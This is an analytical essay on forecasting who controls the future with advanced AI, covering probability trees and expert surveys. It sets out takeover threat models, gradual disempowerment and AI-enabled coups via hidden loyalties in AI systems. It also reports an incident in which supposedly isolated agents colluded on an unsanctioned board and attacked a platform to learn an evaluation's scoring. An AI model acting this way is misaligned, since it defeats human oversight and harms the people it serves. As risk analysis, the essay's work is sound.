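World government, strong defence and coordination would each prevent an evolutionary future. If a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the probability that none occurs is 0.8% if they are independent, but 20% if either all three occur or none do. There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Reliable lie detection, for example, would make both treaties and a world government easier to achieve. Correlation can also be negative, since strong defences make it harder for anyone to conquer the world. If world government and strong defence each have a 30% chance but cannot both occur, and coordination has an independent 30%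 chance, the probability that none occurs is 28%, compared with 34% if all three are independent.

The formula gives a lower bound because a world government might collapse or fail to restrain competition. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can support life. The formula also leaves out human extinction and AI takeover. To include them, Assadi multiplies the result by the probability that neither happens first, so a 30% chance of either would reduce 34% to 24%.

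The bound also assumes that competition is certain to decide the outcome if all three conditions fail. This premise is the most open to question, because competition today seems to leave considerable room for inefficient choices. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at an economic cost, and no rival has displaced them for it. Assadi answers that this slack may be temporary. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for selection to leave only the most competitive institutions. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection will have time to do so.

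### Sudden takeover by AI

Most discussion of AI taking control, as Kulveit and colleagues note, concerns misaligned systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from the ones people intended. The argument is usually something like this:

1. Developers will build AI systems that can plan and act better than people.
2. Some of these systems will be misaligned, and tests will not reveal it.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so misaligned systems will try to gain it when they expect to succeed.
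4. People will be unable to stop them.

Conclusion: one AI system, or a coordinated group, will take control.

Many forecasters' conclusions depend mainly on the second premise. Developers can test a system in only some situations, and they cannot safely test it in a situation where it really could take over the world. Good behaviour in tests is therefore reassuring only if alignment training generalises well to untested situations.

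Research from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how well alignment training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This training cut a model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, so learning to give good advice carried over to acting well. But training directly on cases like the test improved the test score and not the results of separate audits. Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

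These findings make it hard to believe either that alignment training never carries over to new situations or that it reliably does. A forecaster who gave the second premise a probability of 5% or 95% should probably move towards the middle. The experiments provide much less evidence about the third and fourth premises, because the models tested had no opportunity to take power.

A common reply to the fourth premise is that people will be able to keep AI systems apart and use some of them to watch the others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. This is good evidence that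 agents can coordinate when their developer believes they are isolated. It is weaker evidence that they would unite to take power, because all the agents came from one company and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The argument from competition also depends on how well AI systems can coordinate. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, since they could show one another their code to prove that they will keep a promise. Assadi is sceptical, because a neural network may understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains. A forecaster who expects AI systems to coordinate easily should shift probability from a competitive future to an AI-controlled one.

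### Gradual loss of human influence

AI can disempower people without defeating them. Chin and colleagues summarise three mechanisms of disempowerment that Bales described in 2024, of which only the first, domination, requires AI systems to exercise power over people directly. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

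Kulveit and colleagues base their account of gradual disempowerment on six claims, which reduce to four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI will replace most of that work and thought.
3. Voting, spending and protest will not be enough to make up for the lost dependence.
4. As one of these systems drifts away from what people want, it will pull the others with it.

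Conclusion: people will permanently lose meaningful influence.

The first premise is the most original part of the argument, and much of the rest depends on it. Workers receive about 60% of US national output and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy largely consists of people making things for one another. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, as examples of governments that depend less on their citizens and are also less responsive to them. This evidence is not decisive, since Norway has earned large sums from oil for decades and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived.

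Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, the problem would shift to the state. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

The process could start well before AI replaces people outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first lose out to people working with AI assistants. If AI-assisted work costs less but reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing it.

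*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the best reply. Even if wages disappear, someone will still own the machines, and by default the owners will be people. A few governments and companies will lead in AI, and their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose power. It is hard to see why all of them would let that happen. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a small elite in charge. They estimate that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

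If this is right, much of the probability that forecasters assign to gradual disempowerment should go to human control instead, though by very few humans. Defenders of the original argument can reply that this depends on what "solved" means. An AI system that does whatever its developer wants and approves can still help that developer compete in ways that harm everyone. A system that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection would avoid this, but would be much harder to build.

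*Why do we need social singularity?* raises a different objection, that in gradual scenarios every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have historically organised against changes that threatened them, and expectations about AI could cause major conflict before the technology is fully developed. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, so people would have much more leverage before AI replaces them than afterwards.

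### Human control through aligned AI and working institutions

The more hopeful argument for human control also has several parts:

1. Developers will learn to make AI systems reliably do what the people in charge intend.
2. Institutions will hold the people in charge to what the public wants.
3. Those institutions will be able to stop rivals from gaining an advantage by ignoring the public.

Conclusion: human decisions will set the main course of the future.

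The third premise is easy to overlook because public debate concentrates on the first. Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, competition between the owners could produce an outcome none of them wanted. An optimist about alignment can therefore still expect a competitive evolutionary future. In most versions, the third premise requires a world government or strong coordination, the first two of Assadi's conditions. A strong defensive advantage would let many communities run their own affairs, but nobody would control the direction of the world as a whole. People might be content with such a future, but it does not fit neatly into any of the three classes.

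Assadi describes several technologies that could make agreements easier to reach and keep. AI assistants could help leaders negotiate. Countries could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty. Rivals might even build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement whether or not either side still supported it.

But rivals would have to trust the machines. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write software that looks harmless but secretly does something malicious. In 2015 the task was a program for checking whether objects presented for nuclear disarmament were warheads. The winning entry could be made to approve an object with only a tiny amount of fissile material, so a country could have received credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

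Recent talks between the United States and China provide some evidence about coordination. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

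The talks suggest that both governments see a common interest, but they provide little evidence that either would give up a military or economic advantage, which the third premise requires. If a forecaster had given each of Assadi's three conditions an independent 30% chance and now raised coordination to 35%, the probability that none occurs would fall only from 34% to 32%. A treaty with inspections that both countries accepted would justify a much larger change.

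### Human control through a seizure of power

Humans could also stay in control because a few of them take it from everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues:

1. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI will be able to replace those people.
3. A small group could make the AI systems loyal to itself or gain exclusive access to the most capable ones.

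Conclusion: a small group, or even one person, could seize a state and might hold it indefinitely.

The loyalty could be open, as when a head of state insists that military robots obey presidential orders, or secret. For example, the head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until an army was using systems that had it. Those systems would not have to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

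Solving alignment does not remove the risk of a human coup, since an AI system that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes is very useful to an owner who wants to stage one. If alignment fails, the plotters may lose control to their own AI systems. One commenter in an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to check those systems. Forecasters should therefore not treat human coups and AI takeover as independent risks.

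The third premise is the most open to doubt because it depends heavily on what governments and companies do. Forethought itself believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. Companies could audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers so that no one person could direct enough of it for a coup. Competition might also help, since exclusive access ends once rivals have similar systems. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the spread of AI with strong hacking skills will reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's politics. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, though, so the spread of these systems might lead to instability more often than to lasting rule by a few.

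### Control and welfare are separate questions

A world dictatorship that used AI to enforce its orders would be a human-controlled future, and most people would consider it terrible. If a forecaster gives human control a 40% chance and assigns a quarter of that to rule by a small group, the chance of broadly shared human control is 30%, and even that could turn out badly because a well-run democracy can make disastrous choices.

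Losing control is not necessarily bad for people's welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation is going. Some people would call this a catastrophe because humanity could no longer choose its goals, while others might accept it if life was good enough. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Competition can also produce good results, and Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future does not require it to be bad. A survey that asks only for the probability of a "good outcome" therefore cannot show who respondents expect to be in control.

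### Whether early arrangements can last

All these arguments concern a transition to advanced AI, which may be over by 2100. Whether the outcome also settles the far future depends on lock-in. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this term for an event that greatly reduces the uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argue:

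1. Digital storage can preserve detailed goals, and even whole artificial minds, almost without error.
2. An institution run by AGI could keep pursuing those goals faithfully.
3. If the institution were dominant, it could protect itself against disasters and rivals.

Conclusion: such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The first premise is the most secure. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time. Copies stored in many places would also survive a local disaster.

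The second premise is weaker, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. An AGI system has to keep learning, and learning might change its values. They suggest the institution could regularly consult a fresh copy of the original system, or let many systems vote. But systems descended from the same original may all misjudge a new situation in the same way, and voting would not correct that. A very cautious institution could ban the kinds of thinking that might change its values, but this could end progress in philosophy or technology.

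Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution run by AGI could avoid the foreign enemies, ageing leaders, new technology and rebellions that have brought down past regimes. This is a reasonable answer to historical counterexamples such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years, but it does not rule out causes of collapse that nobody has seen yet. They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points of the blog's own case that this century could be the most important ever.

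Another argument is that some kind of lock-in is likely eventually. If society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it has about a 7% chance of doing so by 2100, but a 63% chance within a thousand years. By the same arithmetic, an arrangement that is only fairly stable will probably end eventually. A world government with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

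If lock-in is feasible and someone achieves it, whoever controls the transition may determine the far future. If every arrangement eventually breaks down, competition can shape what follows each time, and a correct forecast for 2100 would provide little information about the year 10,000. But selection can change values only if some values make their holders more competitive. If AGI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a society that wants music could defend itself as effectively as one that wants only to expand.

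Competition can also become locked in. If many independent groups left Earth in different directions, they might soon be too far apart to agree on anything again.

### What the arguments have in common

The arguments for competition, AI control and human control all assume that AI will be able to do nearly all the work that gives people power over one another today, including the work of soldiers and officials. Forecasters disagree about when that will happen, but most of the arguments apply only once AI is close to that point. Because they all assume AI will get there, their agreement is not independent evidence that it will. All of them would be much weaker if AI progress stopped well short of that point.

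They also agree that good AI engineering would not settle the outcome. Even perfectly obedient systems could serve a dictator or intensify competition. Much then depends on who can coordinate. Agreements between governments make broad human control more likely, while secret cooperation among a few officials and executives makes a coup more likely. AI control becomes more likely if AI systems coordinate with one another better than people do. If nobody can coordinate for long, competition determines the outcome.

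## How the structure of a probability tree changes estimates of AI catastrophe

An argument about control becomes a forecast once someone gives each premise a probability. People usually do this with a probability tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event. The probability on a branch assumes that the earlier events on the same path have happened, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

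The best-known tree for AI catastrophe comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Six things have to happen:

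| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
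| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%. Small changes to several steps could explain the increase. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

Someone who accepts every figure except the third, and puts that one at 10%, gets a total of 1.3% and disagrees with Carlsmith only about how hard alignment is. But the tree has no branch for the possibility that catastrophe could happen in an entirely different way.

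### One path or several routes

Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. These invented numbers lead to very different totals, depending on how the events combine:

| Structure | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All four events must happen | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 3.6% |
| The first two together are enough, and so are the last two | 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)(1 − 0.4 × 0.3) | 38.4% |
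| Any one event is enough | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 91.6% |

The calculations for the second and third rows assume that the routes are independent. A sensible forecaster would ask which structure the numbers were for before giving them, because assigning 60% to something that is enough by itself to cause catastrophe means predicting that catastrophe is more likely than not, which is a much stronger claim than assigning 60% to one necessary step.

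Adding routes to Carlsmith's tree has a smaller but still large effect. Suppose gradual disempowerment and an AI-enabled coup each have a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If they are independent of each other and of Carlsmith's route, the total rises from 5.1% to 14%. If they could happen only when the AI takeover Carlsmith describes also happens, the total stays at 5.1%.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) treats survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Six requirements that each have an 80% chance of being met, given the earlier ones, have a 26% chance of all being met. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 74% if these are requirements for survival and 26% if they are requirements for catastrophe.

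The better structure depends on what happens if nobody does anything unusual. Soares's version is plausible if many developers can build dangerous systems and any one of them could cause a disaster. However, humanity has survived earlier threats, including the Cold War, without meeting a list of requirements drawn up in advance. People often respond to warnings in ways the person giving the warning did not foresee.

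The number of steps can also bias the result, because people hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, their estimate can't exceed about 53% for a path with six steps or 28% for one with twelve, even if every step is nearly certain.

### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. Losing political control to AI would not count if people could still run their own lives. They describe four "survival stories":

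- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these survival stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so the arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's tree. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the layers are equally reliable, getting it below 1% requires each to have just over a 68% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably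 confident in these stories. A 68% chance seems modest for a single layer, but it is harder to defend for the fourth layer in a world where the other three have already failed.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the probability of catastrophe is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. As with Assadi's three conditions, correlation matters, because several layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fierce race between countries to build AI. Each layer fails 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time without one, so each fails half the time overall. Multiplying these halves gives 6.25%, but the correct answer is:

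0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The tree can still give the right answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Once the first layer has failed, a race is more likely, so the second layer's chance of failing rises to 68%. If all the earlier layers have failed, the third layer's chance of failing is 76% and the fourth's is 79%. The error comes from estimating each layer's chance of failing separately and then multiplying the estimates as if they were conditional.

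Two people with no information about the risk can still reach different estimates. One who gives each of the four layers even odds gets a 6.25% chance of catastrophe. Another who treats the five possible endings (four kinds of survival and one catastrophe) as equally likely gets 20%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that there may be other ways to survive, so multiplying the probabilities of the four failures gives only an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe. For example, many superhuman AI systems could exist, with the aligned ones keeping the others in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't.

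That comparison is imperfect because we have experience of friends missing parties but not of a civilisation surviving superhuman AI. If a fifth layer had a 20% chance of working when the other four failed, it would lower 6.25% to 5%. The upper bound also applies only to the kind of catastrophe that the tree describes. As Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful system. Their tree would count that outcome as survival because AI had not become extremely powerful.

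### Letting the events race

Carlsmith's tree treats alignment as either hard or not, and leaves out the possibility that researchers solve it before a catastrophe. A health economist who writes under the name Froolow built a version in which events have dates. In each simulation, whichever of three outcomes happens first prevents the other two: a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls, a complete solution to alignment, or some other disaster such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government.

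The figures came mostly from Froolow's survey of 42 people, recruited through online communities that often discuss AI risk. Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew the dates at random from the survey answers. Assuming that someone invents AI with general human-level ability by 2070, the probability of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was 9.8% without the race and 6.7% with it.

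Uncertainty about the dates matters because alignment could be solved before a catastrophe even if the median date for a solution is later. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2080, and a solution in 2040, 2060 or 2090. The median date for a solution is five years after the median date for a catastrophe, but the solution comes first in four of the nine possible pairings.

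Part of the fall of about a third comes from simulations in which another disaster happened before the AI catastrophe could. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once, after which the risk is zero. If they solve it gradually, or for one kind of system and not the next, the benefit of extra time could be smaller. But the risk fell further when Froolow counted a reliable test for misaligned systems as a success.

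Both versions used the same step probabilities, so the difference comes from the structure. But the new structure required information that the old one did not use, including when people expected alignment and how likely other disasters were. A forecaster who had never considered those questions could not have predicted the effect of the change.

It also made the forecast depend on when AI arrives. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had more time to work on alignment. Carlsmith's tree can't show this effect unless someone changes the probabilities by hand.

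### Sampling from the survey answers

Froolow had used the same survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that keeps Carlsmith's structure and looks at how much people disagree about each step. It separates accidents from misuse, so one of the six steps is that nobody deliberately sets the AI a catastrophic task. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. The averages for the 14 self-described experts multiply to 29.6%, mostly because their average was higher, at 75.9%, for the fifth step, whether AI could go on to disempower humanity.

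The essay picks one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplies the six answers, rather than multiplying averages. It repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risk estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was about 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original 18.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives low answers more influence on the total than high ones. If someone gives one step 10%, the total can't be above 10%, even if they give every other step 100%. The result is therefore sensitive to a few very low answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

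The method also assumes that a person's answer to one step tells us nothing about that person's other answers. Suppose one respondent gives every step 90% and another gives every step 20%. Their own totals are 53% and 0.006%, with an average of about 27%. If we mix their answers at random, the average total is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%, because most mixtures include several of the low answers. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the general rule is:

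average of xy = (average of x)(average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if people who give a high answer to one step tend to give high answers to the other. Mixing answers from different people removes it. In the survey, the arithmetic mean was about 17% when each person's six answers stayed together and about 9.7% when answers were mixed. Missing answers make the two figures slightly hard to compare, but the gap is large.

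Whether mixing is appropriate depends on why the answers are correlated. If some respondents are pessimistic by temperament, removing the correlation may improve the estimate. But if they are pessimistic because they expect AI to advance very quickly, which would make it harder both to align and to contain, the correlation is part of their causal model. Mixing then produces combinations of answers that no respondent believes. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is very fragile when the steps are correlated.

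### Which average to act on

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% in one and 39% in the other. The arithmetic mean is 20%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the two, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. The odds are 1/99 and 39/61, and the resulting probability is 7.4%.

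Someone deciding whether to accept the risk should use 20%. Among 200 civilisations in this position, 100 of each kind, we would expect one catastrophe in the safer group and 39 in the other, or 40 in total. An insurer who set premiums at 7.4% would collect too little to cover the expected claims. If the risk in the safer world were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, even if catastrophe were almost certain in the other world.

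The essay's 1.6% is therefore the wrong figure for a bet on whether catastrophe will happen. Given the essay's other assumptions, the right one is the arithmetic mean of its simulations. Each average answers a different question:

| Average | Result in the simulations | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 9.7% | How likely is catastrophe, given the uncertainty about which level of risk is right? |
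| Median | Just under 3% | Which level of risk is as likely to be too high as too low? |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 1.6% | What is a compromise between the forecasts, if tenfold differences in odds all count equally? |

On the scale used by the geometric mean of odds, 1% and 0.1% are about as far apart as 50% and 9%. This mean can be a sensible way to combine the considered forecasts of several people estimating the same thing, and it has done well in some tests, but it is not suited to averaging over possible worlds when only one of them can be real.

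The essay took its sampling method from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) on why we see no signs of alien civilisations, where a similar calculation does change the answer. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. Uncertainty matters there because we want to know the probability that the number is zero. For AI, we want to know the probability of catastrophe, which the arithmetic mean already gives.

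Researchers in the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project showed the same effect with an interactive version of Carlsmith's tree, built in the modelling program Analytica. The model includes estimates from experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and users can add their own. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9% chance of catastrophe, but the answers varied widely. The researchers fitted a curve to the variation at each step, so the model gives a distribution of probabilities instead of a single total. About 10% of that distribution was above 17%.

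They then steadily increased the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's original figures, and the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The arithmetic mean hardly changed, because a few very high results balanced the many low ones. If the tree instead lists problems that humanity must solve to survive, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, so the median risk goes up. The shift in the median should not change anyone's decisions, because its direction depends on how the same question is framed.

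The spread can still be useful. In the two-world example, it would be very valuable to find out which world is real, because a 39% risk would justify much more extensive precautions than a 1% risk. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends concentrating on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because estimates for that step contributed most to the difference between the safe and dangerous simulations. That is reasonable advice if the spread reflects facts that research could discover. But two respondents might both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome will depend on luck, and the other because they think containment is either easy or nearly impossible but don't know which. Research could help the second respondent much more than the first, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

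### What a tree can't show

Changing a probability tree is a good way to find out which assumptions affect its estimate, but it can't show whether the tree has the right branches.

Surveys that use a single tree tend to hide this problem. Froolow's search for quantified models of AI catastrophe found eleven, but these were Carlsmith's tree and ten reviews that gave different numbers for the same steps. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, and the Analytica model has no total for them. Any spread calculated from the remaining answers reflects disagreement about the numbers among people willing to use the tree and leaves out disagreement over its structure.

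A tree can also leave out possibilities because of how it defines a step. Workshop participants who discussed the Analytica model found that the threshold of $1 trillion in damage did not fit several scenarios well. In one, AI systems gain power gradually and legally because people keep delegating decisions to them. A forecaster could expect that to happen and still give the fourth step a low probability.

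CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares assessing AI risk to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides. Of those three, one has a star and two are blank. The probability of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and thinking harder about the visible sides won't narrow that range. Grossi calls a related problem state-space uncertainty, which means not knowing all the states the world could be in.

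Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

One of their examples was the fear that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If the risk given such a mistake is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

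The correction works differently for a tree that gives 5.1%, because a mistake could easily have made that figure too high. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tree is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 3.9%, but if it is 20%, the total rises to 9.6%. Forecasters can't tell from the tree which is more likely. The Analytica model lets users decide how much weight to give more general considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster came true and whether more intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones. These two considerations push the estimate in opposite directions.

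Forecasters can also add a branch for routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. If these routes have an independent 3% chance of causing one, Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 8%. The 3% is a guess, but leaving out the branch amounts to setting the probability of those routes at zero.

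## What surveys and expert panels show about the sources of disagreement

A probability tree divides up a problem in one way, whereas survey respondents answering the same question may each divide it up differently. Surveys should therefore be useful for studying how causal models affect forecasts, but most collect only numbers, not the reasoning behind them.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined estimates gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues cited these two dates.

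The 69-year gap between them runs in the wrong direction. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. The same thing happened in all three waves of the survey for which Grace and colleagues give results:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
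|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first wave, already described the two questions as logically similar. Each researcher answered only one of them, so none had to confront the contradiction.

Several differences between the questions could contribute to the gap. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations put more emphasis on employment and came after questions about particular jobs, which may have led people to picture the hardest job they could think of. People may also feel that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the work and winning the client's trust. The data can't show how much each of these matters. The answers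 to the two questions diverge mainly at later dates. For a 10% chance, the 2023 answers were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

Other details of wording also affect the answers. Researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year made later forecasts than those who gave a year for a fixed probability. The effect can be very large for rare events. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The change in question format can explain this 750,000-fold difference without any change in people's causal models.

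The forecast dates from Grace and colleagues are also getting old. They come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which published new charts of the answers in December 2024 but had listed no newer round of the survey on its blog as of January 2026.

### Which catastrophe people have in mind

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey asks about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Grace replies that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Both points seem right, because an extinction estimate can show how worried people are, but two people can give the same estimate while expecting quite different events.

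An older survey did ask about mechanisms. In August 2020, three researchers contacted 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among these explanations:

- one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world
- many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from people
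- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence for good
- AI makes a war between humans much worse
- someone deliberately misuses AI
- something else happens

The median answers for the five named explanations were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Although the medians were similar, most respondents thought some explanations were much likelier than others, and they disagreed about which. Every explanation was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave three or more explanations no more than 10% each.

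Suppose two of these people each put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10%, but one thinks the most likely cause is war and the other thinks it is a hostile AI system. The first might want arms control and the second more alignment research. A treaty that made war much less likely would greatly reduce the first person's estimate and hardly change the second's. Their agreement on the total is therefore a poor guide to what either would forecast if circumstances changed.

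The survey has clear weaknesses as evidence about views today. It is six years old, its explanations overlap, and respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. It also didn't ask respondents to estimate the total risk, so it can't show how often people who agree on the total disagree about the cause.

### The safety leaders' survey

In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk work, estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled up the mean.

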